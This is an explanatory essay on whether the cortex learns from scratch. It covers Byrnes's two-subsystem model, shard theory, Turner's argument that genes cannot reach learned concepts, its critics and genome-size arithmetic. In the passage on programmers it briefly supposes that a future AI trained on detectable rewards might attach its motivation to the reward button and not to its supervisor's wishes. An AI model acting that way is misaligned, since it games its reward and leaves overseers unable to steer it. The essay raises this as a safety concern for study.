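# Does the cortex learn from scratch? The evidence, and what it means for how values form

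## What the hypothesis claims, and what it does not

The learning-from-scratch hypothesis holds that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up most of the human brain, at first send signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only by learning during the animal's lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, work from birth because genes lay down much of their circuitry. Steven Byrnes states the hypothesis most explicitly in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), part of a series on the safety of future AI systems that would learn as brains do. He first published the series in 2022 and has revised it several times since. Shard theory, an account of how human values grow out of rewarded experience, rests on a similar premise.

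### Brain parts and basic terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses. These pulses affect other neurons through junctions called synapses, which vary in strength. A pulse through a strong synapse may push the receiving cell close to firing, while one through a weak synapse hardly affects it. A circuit's behavior depends largely on which cells connect to which, and how strongly. A learning rule specifies how those strengths change according to what happens in the circuit. For example, a rule might strengthen a synapse whenever the cells on both sides of it were active just before a reward.

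Artificial neural networks work in a loosely similar way. Their connection strengths are numbers called weights, which programmers usually set at random before training. At first the network produces noise, but training changes the weights in small steps that gradually make the output useful. In reinforcement learning, these steps are guided by a reward signal, a number that indicates whether recent events were good or bad but not what action would have been better. The same learning program can get good at chess or Go, depending on which game it plays and is rewarded for winning.

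Byrnes uses "cortex" in its broad sense, for what anatomists also call the pallium. It includes the neocortex, the folded, six-layered outer sheet whose functions include vision, language and planning. It also includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and part of the amygdala, a cluster of cells with a role in fear and other emotions. The striatum, beneath the cortex, takes part in choosing actions and learning from reward. It consists of the caudate, the putamen, the nucleus accumbens and some smaller structures. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps to coordinate movement. The brainstem joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It runs breathing and many reflexes, and has its own small centres for sight and hearing. The hypothalamus, just above the brainstem, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones.

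### The claim and its anatomical boundary

In the next essay of the series, *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes gives the two groups of brain parts their names. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum form the Learning Subsystem. The hypothalamus and brainstem, with a few small structures such as the habenula and the pineal gland, form the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem holds specific instructions for living as a member of a particular species: get goosebumps when cold, contract these muscles in order to vomit. It also sends reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem, hence the name. Byrnes uses this to explain how people and squirrels could have roughly similar learning algorithms in their cortex and still end up so different. A squirrel's brainstem might send out reward for burying nuts, and a human's for gaining social status. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

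By the figures Byrnes cites, the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes gives the total as more than 90%, slightly above the sum of these rounded figures. The original total was 96%, but Byrnes lowered it in July 2024 after excluding the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the pallidum, which is next to the striatum. The January 2026 version keeps the change. Byrnes still thinks one of the thalamus's main functions is to form part of the cortex's learning machinery, but it does other things too. The first version had put the whole telencephalon, the division of the brain that contains the cortex, striatum and pallidum, on the learning side. Byrnes now thinks parts of the pallidum are basically an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, and that other parts could be classified either way, depending on where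 one decides a learning algorithm's inputs and outputs begin.

So the line depends partly on function, which leaves room for judgment. Byrnes also expects minor exceptions, such as the olfactory bulb, which develops as part of the cortex but reportedly works more like part of the thalamus. If any innate circuit found in the cortex could be reclassified as not "really" cortex, no evidence could count against the hypothesis. The revisions so far do not look like attempts to do this, since they only narrowed the claim, but a fair test has to specify in advance which structures the hypothesis covers.

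Byrnes compares the initial state of these parts to a deep neural network with random weights, and to a memory with nothing stored in it yet, such as a blank flash drive or the hippocampus. The network is scrambled and the drive is empty, but both fit the definition of learning from scratch, which concerns only whether the outputs are useful. In *Two subsystems* Byrnes adds that the billions or trillions of adjustable quantities in the Learning Subsystem, probably synaptic strengths, start at random values. This randomness is local, because genes determine which regions connect to which, leaving to chance only which cells connect within a small neighbourhood. Local randomness would make the outputs useless at first, but orderly wiring could also be useless to the animal until it learned. Finding orderly wiring in a newborn cortex would therefore count against local randomness, but might not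 count against learning from scratch.

### What genes may still supply

None of this makes the cortex a blank slate. Byrnes lists four things that genes may build into a part that learns from scratch:

- learning rules, which determine how connections change in response to events
- inference rules, which determine what signals to send out now, given what the system has already learned
- the large-scale wiring plan, including where inputs arrive and where outputs go
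- settings such as the learning rate, which may differ between regions, change with age (as in the sensitive periods of childhood) or shift from moment to moment under the influence of chemicals like acetylcholine

These ingredients also don't have to be simple. Byrnes writes that the hypothesis would still hold if 50,000 patches of cortex ran 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms, although he believes the cortex is far more uniform than that.

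Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, show how a system can have strong built-in biases and still learn from scratch. Their designers build in a preference for patterns among neighbouring pixels and make the network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. These assumptions about images greatly speed up learning, but the network still cannot tell a cat from a car before it is trained.

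A formula by the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, helps to place the hypothesis. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, reproduces it:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Marcus defines an empiricist as someone who assumes no innate knowledge, no innate formats of representation and only minimal innate algorithms, and who attributes the rest to experience. Byrnes doesn't fit that description. He assumes no innate knowledge in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, but his definition doesn't limit how rich their innate algorithms can be or restrict their formats of representation. He also thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a lot of innate knowledge.

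That last point is one reason Byrnes refuses to side with nurture over nature. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another brainstem circuit for running away. They don't need to learn this response, and the hypothesis allows any number of such instincts, provided they sit outside the parts of the brain that learn from scratch.

The other reason is that an animal can learn things that its environment does not teach. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately judge what a good song sounds like but contains no instructions for singing one. A learning-from-scratch system could learn to sing it by trial and error, with the innate judgment as its reward. The finished song would be typical of the species, and most people would rightly call it innate, even though the circuit that produces it started out useless. The example is invented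 but has some basis in fact. Byrnes cites Gadagkar and colleagues, who in 2016 found neurons in the songbird brainstem that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a pattern resembling a reward for song quality, and that send it specifically to the vocal motor system. It is less clear how the bird judges its own singing. It may compare the sound with an innate template or with one it learned from adult birds.

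Plasticity, the capacity of the nervous system to change durably, is a much wider category than learning from scratch. A study of mice by Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020), as Byrnes describes it, concerns a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. The circuit is plastic because it changes durably, but what changes is in effect a counter, a single adjustable quantity in a mechanism with a genetically fixed purpose. Byrnes calls such quantities "idiosyncratic mutable variables". Another example is a rat circuit that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. In a third, the brainstem keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned, even in animals that wear prism glasses, perhaps by adjusting as few as eight numbers.

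A learning-from-scratch system may have thousands or millions of adjustable quantities, and a larger one would probably perform better after training, but it is hard to say what enlarging a fight counter would mean. Byrnes concedes that there is no sharp boundary between the two categories in principle, but finds that real cases clearly belong to one or the other.

Plasticity in the hypothalamus therefore does not count against the hypothesis, and plasticity in the cortex is weaker support for it than it may seem, because a circuit can have an innate function and still be open to change. *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015) argues that the brain's plasticity does not undermine the view that some concepts are innate.

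### Which kind of innateness is at stake

The word "innate" is also hard to define. Mameli and Bateson (2006) examined many candidate scientific definitions and judged none of them entirely satisfactory. It is more practical to ask what genes are supposed to specify physically. Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, sorted the possibilities into constraints on representations, on architecture and on timing. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, later gave examples of each in brains and in artificial networks. Byrnes's position on the Learning Subsystem maps onto these three categories as follows.

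| Kind of innateness | In a brain | In an artificial network | Byrnes on the Learning Subsystem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representational | particular synapses, specific microcircuits | weights that a programmer sets by hand before training | denies it |
| Architectural: single units | types of neuron, firing thresholds, learning rules | activation function, learning algorithm, learning rate | accepts it |
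| Architectural: local | number of layers, density of cells, recurring circuits | number of layers and units, with or without feedback | accepts it |
| Architectural: global | connections between regions, entry points of the senses | separate subnetworks with their own inputs and outputs | accepts it |
| Timing | waves of synapse growth and pruning, order in which the senses mature | order of the training data, changing learning rates | accepts it |

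Representational innateness does exist in nature. Elman's example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose genetically identical individuals each have 959 body cells and virtually identical wiring. For the cortex, however, Elman and colleagues thought representational innateness was "rarely, if ever, a tenable position". Since they identified knowledge with specific patterns of synaptic connections, they inferred that probably no higher-level knowledge is innate. They also insisted that they were not empiricists and that the blank-slate approach was doomed to failure. Architecture and timing might favour some piece of knowledge so strongly that nearly every child acquires it, but the knowledge would still have to develop. Their computer model of imprinting in chicks combined a "subcortical" bias with a "cortical" learner, much like the division Byrnes draws across the whole brain.

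Byrnes's emphasis differs from that of Elman and colleagues, who were mainly arguing about human cognition and whether genes spell out grammar or physics in cortical synapses. Byrnes needs representational innateness to be false in one set of structures and true in another, because the Steering Subsystem can't steer without ready-made detectors and responses.

### Who accepts it and who rejects it

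Few neuroscientists have taken a public position on the hypothesis as a whole. Byrnes suspects that most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. One veteran of the field told him that the question was too reminiscent of the nature–nurture debate, which everyone had tired of after the 1990s. Byrnes rewrote his survey of opinion for the January 2026 edition, as he explains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). He calls the result a caricature, and much of it is guesses about what people would say if asked.

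Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who divide the brain into an old part and a new one, to agree with most or all of the hypothesis. *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, is the closest match Byrnes has found in print. It separates "hard-wired" from "soft-wired" domains along nearly the same boundary as the hypothesis.

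Byrnes counts most evolutionary psychologists as opponents of the hypothesis, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think of the mind as a collection of evolved modules. In a 1994 passage that Elman quotes, Pinker writes of language that "it is a certain wiring of the microcircuitry that is essential", and suggests that the rest of cognition may also consist of complex circuits that natural selection designed for particular problems. This is representational innateness almost by definition. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke came close to it in the same year. In a passage that Elman and colleagues reproduce, she writes that infants have initial knowledge of objects, which may mature or be triggered by experience, but which learning does not appear to shape. Byrnes also counts as opponents people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that natural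 selection gives each newborn a cortex with weights that already work.

Byrnes counts Joshua Tenenbaum among the opponents, but that classification is less certain. Tenenbaum builds models of thought that come with rich starting knowledge, and he co-wrote a well-known 2017 paper, with Brenden Lake as first author, on the "start-up software" of the mind. But Buckner points out that the paper officially leaves open whether this software is innate or learned very early in childhood, and Byrnes would predict very early learning. Similar doubts apply to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom Byrnes criticizes for treating the brain as a single unit when discussing learning in a 2019 paper. Buckner reads the same paper as an argument that genes specify general wiring motifs and are unlikely to encode knowledge of particular domains, which is fairly close to Byrnes's view of the cortex.

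Philosophers have recently restated both sides of the old debate over where concepts come from. In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) defend rationalism with seven arguments that many concepts, across many domains, are either innate or the product of "rationalist learning mechanisms", a term that in their earlier work means innate, special-purpose systems. The candidates they have proposed include systems for objects, number, kinship, danger and morality. Buckner defends what he calls origin empiricism, the view that the mind's simple concepts first arise when general-purpose operations transform sensory input. His account allows innate faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, as long as they are not tied to one subject matter.

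Buckner disagrees with Laurence and Margolis about how specialized the innate equipment is. Byrnes's claim is about where in the brain ready-made content sits, and whether the cortex has any at the start, so accepting it does not mean siding with Buckner. An innate mechanism that can learn only about kinship, and begins with no useful output, would support Laurence and Margolis without contradicting the learning-from-scratch hypothesis. So would an innate face detector in the brainstem. Their view conflicts with Byrnes's only where it requires a usable concept to be present in the cortex before the cortex has learned anything.

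### When does a brain start?

In a computer, a program initializes the weights before training begins. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, a reader named Jan asked whether the corresponding moment in a brain is when the neural tube forms, when the first synapses appear, when the pruning of surplus synapses ends, or at birth. Neurons are already active while they grow. Their activity changes the circuit by adding and removing connections and adjusting their strength, and the changed circuit then produces different activity. Dividing these steps into "initialization" and "refinement" seemed to Jan to be a matter of taste.

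Byrnes replied by asking about algorithms instead of tissue. If someone wrote code that did the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reasons, might it look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm? Jan found this conceivable, and agreed that whatever natural selection had put into the cortex might not be strictly necessary, but assumed that such a program would take a different and perhaps slower route to the same end. Byrnes objected that he meant something stricter, a program that learns from as little data as the neocortex does and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Jan was no longer persuaded. Jan wrote that an argument about algorithms has to show that the proposed system can do what a mind does and then find its components in the brain, and that Byrnes had skipped the first step. The complaint seems fair, because the possibility of such a program is a reason to take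 the hypothesis seriously but is hardly evidence about real brains.

Jan also raised a problem with the definition itself. Built-in information can be in the learning rule as well as in the starting weights, and the rule can transfer it to the weights very quickly. For example, a rule's first step could be to set every synapse to its adult value. A cortex with that rule would be useless for an instant and fully competent afterwards, and it would have "learned" everything. It is then unclear what is gained by insisting that the starting weights contain no information. Byrnes's own wording suggests an answer, since he describes learning rules as changing connections "in a situation-dependent way". A rule that sets the same values whatever happens doesn't fit that description, so it counts as growth rather than learning.

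Learning before birth is a harder case. Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that "useless at birth" is a simplification, because learning can begin in the womb, from sounds, movements and bodily sensations. He adds that retinal waves, bursts of activity that the immature retina produces by itself, could act as fake sensory data. A cortex trained on them might be well prepared for vision when the eyes first open, and it would still count as having learned from scratch, even though genes help to shape the process that produces the waves. The hypothesis can therefore accommodate many findings in newborns. But an important use of the hypothesis is to argue that genes cannot refer to learned concepts, because nothing fixes in advance which neurons will encode them. That argument is weaker wherever training on self-generated activity reliably puts the same content in the same place.

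### What would count against it

The clearest counterexample would be a behaviour that helps a newborn animal, depends on its cortex, striatum or cerebellum, and appears before the animal could have learned it. Byrnes advises asking first whether the reported behaviour is real, since some famous findings about infants are in dispute. Researchers then need to rule out earlier learning, because a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds of experience, and even a newborn has had months in the womb. Finally, they need to trace the behaviour to a brain region, because Byrnes predicts unlearned responses that run through the brainstem. Ideally, an experimenter would block or scramble the developing brain's own activity and then look for the function. If a useful cortical response still appeared on schedule, it would be very hard to describe as learned.

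Evidence about wiring tests the hypothesis less directly. If genetically identical animals had the same cell-to-cell connections in a patch of cortex before those cells had ever been active, local randomness would be false, at least in that patch. This would count against learning from scratch only if the circuit were also useful to the animal.

Newborns' abilities don't settle whether the cortex learns from scratch as long as nobody knows which part of the brain is responsible for them. Neither does the fact that functions sit in much the same place from one adult brain to another. Buckner reports that Marcus takes this regularity as a sign of a genetic contribution. It is, but genes could be contributing only the large-scale wiring. If signals from the eyes always arrive at the back of the cortex, vision will develop there regardless of the initial state of the local synapses.

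Byrnes puts most weight on a different kind of test, which is to ask how the cortex could have learned each thing it does and what signal could have taught it. He accepts that if some ability could not be explained this way, that would suggest the hypothesis is wrong. He reports that years of trying to explain facts of psychology and neuroscience under this restriction have gone well, and that this is the largest source of his confidence. It is also the hardest part of his case for others to check. An ingenious theorist can usually think of some way a skill might have been learned, so a good record of such explanations is much weaker evidence than a single experiment in which the cortex had the chance to show an unlearned skill and failed to.

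## How the hypothesis enters arguments about where values come from

If the cortex starts out without any concepts, genes cannot simply attach good or bad feelings to the concepts of friendship, status or death. Most people still grow up to care about all three, and shard theory and Byrnes's work both try to explain how. Both add their own claims to the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, so their accounts of values could be wrong even if the hypothesis is right.

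### From a taste to a preference

Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues (2022) introduced shard theory in *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays. The main essay, by Pope and Turner, makes three assumptions:

- The cortex starts out with basically random local wiring.
- The brain does self-supervised learning: it constantly predicts its own incoming signals and learns from its errors. Over time this produces a world model, the body of concepts and predictions that a person uses to understand things and to plan.
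- The brain does reinforcement learning. Innate circuits send out reward, which strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Pope added that infants probably have an innate tendency to look at faces. This tendency affects what they learn about, and so what they come to value, but it isn't clearly an example of either kind of learning.

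Pope and Turner use "value" to mean any learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. This is much broader than the everyday meaning and covers a liking for one brand of chocolate as well as a commitment to honesty. Byrnes has complained repeatedly that he would call such things "desires". He imagines someone who likes a certain chocolate, a certain river, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things, and considers it obvious that no one has 5,000 separate genes for liking them. Hardly anyone would dispute, then, that people learn most "values" in this broad sense. The disagreement is about a much smaller number, such as love of family, that nearly everyone shares.

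The main example in the essay is a baby who learns to want juice. The baby starts with no concept of juice. When it happens to get some in its mouth, innate circuits detect the sugar and send out reward. The reward strengthens the computations that were active just before, including the ones that made the baby grab a pouch right in front of it. This makes the baby more likely to grab a pouch the next time one appears there, and that tendency is the beginning of a shard.

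Often the pouch is out of reach, and the baby gets juice only if it first turns or crawls towards the pouch, so reward strengthens those movements too. Meanwhile, self-supervised learning builds a world model in which a pouch still exists when it is out of sight. Once the baby has this model, working out where a pouch might be leads to juice more often, and reward strengthens that too. Eventually the child can imagine several plans and compare their likely results. The juice shard makes the child more likely to choose plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, while other shards favour other plans. Pope and Turner call this "bidding".

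The reward responded only to a taste, but the child now has a preference about objects in the world. Genes had to supply a sugar detector and some learning rules, but they didn't have to supply anything that could recognize a pouch.

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares this account with research on learning and finds that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation or an action with a reward. But it argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less tied to particular contexts. This seems right about the juice story, since people can lose their taste for a food just by reading that it is contaminated, without a bad experience of eating it.

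### The inaccessibility argument

The juice shard could start from sugar because the tongue detects sugar. No sense organ detects death or cheating. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes cannot build a circuit to detect people's thoughts about such things either. The argument has four steps:

1. A concept such as death is part of a person's world model. People learn their world models, probably in the cortex, which probably starts out locally random.
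2. Nobody could predict which neurons will come to encode the concept, or in what pattern. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. A circuit that responds to the concept needs input from the neurons that encode it, so genes could build the circuit in advance only by specifying those neurons.
4. Genes therefore cannot directly specify a circuit that is active when a person thinks about death and inactive otherwise. Nor can they make people afraid of death by connecting such a circuit to fear.

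Byrnes makes the same point with invented numbers. The concept of death may end up in the same part of the temporal lobe in most people, but genes can't wire neurons 89642 and 976387 to the brain's fear circuits, because those neurons will encode something else in the next person. Young children have no concept of death at all. (Byrnes doubts that humans have an innate fear of death in the first place.)

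Turner also concludes that genes cannot directly specify a circuit that detects whether you are thinking about your family or about cheating on your partner, or whether you think someone is scamming you or has higher status than you. The same conclusion covers biases like the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what you have already spent on it. Turner had previously assumed that genes could influence such things by detecting the relevant thought and producing reward.

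Signals from the senses are different, because they arrive at fixed places. Genes determine where the retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, are located. Genes could therefore also specify a circuit that takes input from these cells, detects cute faces and sends out a reward signal. Such a circuit would respond to a pattern of light, but not to the thought of a baby.

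The word "directly" matters because genes help produce every concept a person has, much as programmers help produce everything in a trained neural network by choosing the training method and data. But that doesn't mean the programmers can tell when the network is representing a tree.

The second step matters most. Turner says in a footnote that learning from scratch is sufficient for inaccessibility but not necessary. The concept of death could still end up in an unpredictable place in a cortex with some useful innate circuits, so finding such circuits would not by itself refute the argument.

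Turner ends with three possibilities and says that at least one must be true:

- People can somehow solve the inaccessibility problem when they design AI, and the genome has already solved it.
- The genome solves the problem in a way that people cannot copy for AI.
- The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting mental events.

Turner believes the third, which is compatible with the others because it leaves room for exceptions. Genes might reach a handful of concepts by some trick and fail to reach the rest. Turner first put the probability that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 4%. He raised it to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022, partly because of a 1950s critique by the psychologist Daniel Lehrman. Lehrman pointed out that pecking in chicks, supposedly an instinct, develops from movements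 the embryo makes inside the egg. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the word "innate", but it is hard to see why it should lower the probability much, since pecking is a movement and not a thought.

The third step of the argument has a gap, because genes would not need to specify the right neurons in advance if the brain could find them later. One commenter on Turner's essay suggested a deliberately crude method. Genes could encode something like ten pictures of trees, and once the cortex had learned about the world, the brain could search for the neurons that responded most strongly to those pictures and connect to them. The commenter thought that a few rough clues might even pick out the concept of death, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to do anything. Turner replied that many of these clues are themselves concepts inaccessible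 to the genome. Turner agreed that such schemes are possible in theory but expected them to fail in practice, and gave a probability of 4–8% that they explain a significant share of human mental events. This estimate is an informed guess about what evolution can build and does not follow from the four steps.

### How innate circuits could make use of learned concepts

Byrnes also thinks that genes can't specify the right neurons in advance, but he proposes a way for the brain to find them by learning. In *Two subsystems* he writes that the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to our common-sense understanding of the world. It can respond to eating by producing digestive enzymes, but he argues that we should assume it has no information about concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce unless we can explain how that information reaches it.

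The mouse's innate escape from birds illustrates the problem. To a mouse, an approaching bird looks like a dark, growing blob high in its field of view. The visual cortex might not learn to recognize this pattern, and even if it did, genes couldn't specify which of its neurons to connect to the escape circuit. The mouse therefore needs a second visual system outside the cortex, the superior colliculus in the brainstem. Taste and smell also have separate pathways to the two subsystems. In fruit flies, smells go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to a second structure, the lateral horn. The neuroscientist David Linden has called this kind of duplication clumsy design, the result of evolution's lack of foresight, but Byrnes considers it necessary. The double pathways fit his theory well, but they would also exist if evolution had simply added new systems without removing old ones.

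Byrnes proposes two ways an innate circuit could influence what a person thinks about debt or popularity. In the simpler one, the circuit sends out reward after certain events, and the Learning Subsystem then learns what led to them, as in the juice example. The other relies on what he calls Thought Assessors, groups of neurons in the Learning Subsystem that learn to predict what particular circuits in the Steering Subsystem are about to do.

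Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, gave a worked example in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Something small, dark and fast skitters towards you. Your superior colliculus detects it without any concept of a spider, and you flinch. Certain neurons, perhaps in the hypothalamus, are active whenever you flinch. The flinch may count as a negative reward, so you learn to avoid whatever led to it. Meanwhile, a group of neurons in a region such as the amygdala learns to predict only whether you are about to flinch. The group's input includes activity from the world model, where some neurons encode spiders. Because those spider neurons were active just before the flinch, their connections to the group get stronger.

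A textbook learning rule is enough to show how this could work. Suppose that the spider neurons are the predictor's only active input, and that their connection has a strength *w*, which is also the prediction. After each event, *w* changes by

Δ*w* = η(*r* − *w*)

where *r* is 1 if you flinched and 0 if you didn't, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.2 and *w* starts at 0, then three flinches raise it to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. Nothing in the rule depends on where the spider neurons are. Genes have to fix the source of the flinch signal, the place where the predictor sends its output and a broad pool of possible inputs. Learning then selects the useful inputs from the pool.

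Patel asked how this could explain why you react when someone says there is a spider on your back, since nobody has trained the predictor on that sentence. Marblestone replied that the sentence activates the same spider neurons in the world model. Once the predictor has connected to those neurons, anything that brings spiders to mind can trigger it, including a book about spiders. The superior colliculus could never generalize this way, because it works only with simple visual features.

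Plain reward learning also fails to explain a case that Pope described to Filan. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated and learned to avoid. They then injected the rats with a substance that mimics the effects of severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, even though the salty water had never been rewarding. Pope and Byrnes both think the rats' brains had learned to predict the taste of salt, and so had connected an innate signal to whatever part of the world model represented the sprayer. When the body seemed to need salt, an innate circuit could make everything that predicted salt attractive. This is good evidence that brains store predictions of specific innate signals as well as a record of past reward. It doesn't show whether the cortex learned from scratch, because a rat with some innate knowledge could store the same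 predictions.

Social feelings are harder to explain. Marblestone imagines describing a theory badly on the podcast and then feeling ashamed at the thought that Yann LeCun, a famous AI researcher, might be listening. Podcasts are too recent for humans to have evolved a specific response to them. A predictor could link the thought of LeCun's disapproval to shame, but only if some innate signal had already trained it in simpler situations. That signal is easy to name for flinching, but for status and friendship Marblestone refers to innate heuristics without describing them in detail.

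Laughter is one of the better-developed examples. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone describes Byrnes's idea that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, such as during tickling. A predictor of laughter could later learn to respond to jokes or awkward moments. Marblestone writes that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats.

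Byrnes predicts that there are perhaps hundreds or thousands of such predictors, mostly in the striatum and closely related structures. The essay offers indirect support from two findings. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects most of the innate complexity. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, as expected if each compartment learns to predict something different. Neither finding shows that an innate signal has ever trained a human brain to connect shame to a concept like "important scientist", and Marblestone admits that the theory is far from validated in its details.

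### The same problem for programmers

Turner and Byrnes are interested in the brain partly because they think AI programmers face a similar problem. Turner imagines a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The obvious goal would count the trees in the AI's world model. The programmer can't write code in advance that reliably finds the concept of a tree, because the world model doesn't exist before training and nobody knows how it will encode trees.

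Byrnes expects future brain-like AI to have a Steering Subsystem that programmers write. An innate drive to do whatever the AI's human supervisor wants would be a natural one to include, but Byrnes notes that no one knows how to write it. "What my supervisor wants" is a learned concept, like "tree" or "death". Programmers can reward things a computer can detect, such as a button press, and could train predictors of them. They would then have to hope that the AI connects its motivation to the concept they had in mind and not to the button.

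The comparison is imperfect because programmers can examine a network after training it and then change the reward, whereas genes can't be revised in response to what an individual's brain has learned. But natural selection could test variants over many generations, while Turner expects people to have very few attempts at building highly capable AI. If brains solve the problem with learned predictors, programmers might be able to copy the method, but they would still need to choose innate signals that lead to kindness instead of selfishness.

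### Does the conclusion follow?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejects Turner's reasoning without disputing where the brain stores its concepts. Turner had written that the genome cannot "scan" a brain to find the concept of death. Miller replied that genomes never need to scan anything. A mutation slightly changes how a body part or a behaviour develops, and if the new version works better, the mutation spreads. Spines, hearts, retinas and antibodies evolved this way, without any mechanism for reading the finished design back into DNA. If the lack of a scanner ruled out complex adaptations, Miller argued, it would rule out all of these too. Miller separately argues that the heritability of values counts against shard theory.

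Pope answered that the argument concerns a more specific difficulty, which is that a circuit specified by genes has to connect to a concept that forms later and in an unpredictable place. This limits which mechanisms can work, just as the laws of chemistry limit what can happen in a cell. Pope did not doubt that genes influence values, and was asking how they do so within these limits.

Pope's reply seems right about spines and hearts, whose parts develop in predictable places. One of Miller's own examples even supports it. Genes specify a process that produces a huge variety of antibodies at random, rather than the antibody against a particular new virus. The cells whose antibodies happen to bind to the virus then multiply. But the example also shows how much genes can achieve without specifying the result. People reliably become immune to viruses their ancestors never met, and they might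 just as reliably come to care about their families.

Another critic thinks that evolution had largely solved the problem before there was a cortex. This critic, who was reviewing Turner's essay, is very probably Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher. In older remarks in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit had already complained that a similar theory ignored the signals the brain receives from the body. The reviewer points out that early animals had innate control systems for hunger, danger and other needs. When evolution added brain areas that learn, it connected them to the old systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The new areas learn partly by predicting these bodily signals, so their concepts become bound to the old systems by default. The reviewer says anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing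 the body's fear response.

Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this and expected that some of it happens, but asked how anyone knows that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. In an earlier exchange about the same idea, Turner had accepted that evolution could build on older control systems but couldn't see how that made love for family easier to explain.

The self-test with the armed stranger shows that a thought can trigger an old bodily response in an adult. Turner, Byrnes and the reviewer would all expect that, so the test doesn't settle the matter. It also doesn't show how the connection formed, or whether connections of this kind explain loyalty as well as fear. The reviewer's proposal is close to Byrnes's. In both, learned parts of the brain become connected to innate signals by predicting them. The main difference is that Byrnes attributes this prediction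 to specialized predictors, while the reviewer treats it as part of what the higher areas do anyway.

By 2023 Pope's own position was close to this. Filan asked how genes could make some people more religious than others if they can't detect religious thoughts. Pope answered that genes can influence anything that correlates, even roughly, with something they can detect. A reward circuit might respond to awe, for example, and make religious gatherings more attractive to some people than to others. Filan objected that awe might itself be learned, and in different places in different brains. Pope replied that the circuit could respond to a pattern instead of a fixed place in the brain. Pope's example was that whatever tends to accompany both hunger and pain is more likely to be anger than anything else.

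If this is possible, inaccessibility means only that genes can't specify the connection to a concept in advance. The same connection could still form in nearly everyone. How reliably it forms depends on how many innate signals there are and how closely they track the things that matter. Pope and Turner call the reward circuitry "crude", a word Byrnes would not use. He guesses that a full description of it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. If those thousands of lines specify well-chosen signals, a cortex that learned everything from scratch could still produce many of the shared human motives that evolutionary psychologists attribute to innate modules.

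## Theory and simulation: genome size, cortical uniformity and untrained networks

The small size of the human genome rules out less about how the cortex begins than people often suppose. A popular argument holds that the cortex starts out random because the genome is far too small to describe a brain, and the arithmetic behind that argument is sound.

### Counting bits

DNA has four letters, so each base pair can carry at most 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, takes the human brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses in all. Picking out one target cell among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A complete list of connections would therefore need

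10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The estimate leaves out the strength of each synapse and assumes that the whole genome is used to specify connections. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is over 40 times as large as a human's, would be too small by a factor of about 15,000.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate the genome's capacity at about 200 million bits, while a table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons has only about 91,000 entries.

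So human genes cannot contain a separate instruction for every synapse, but they can contain rules, and a short rule can produce any number of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Another rule could make cells with one surface molecule connect only to cells with a different one.

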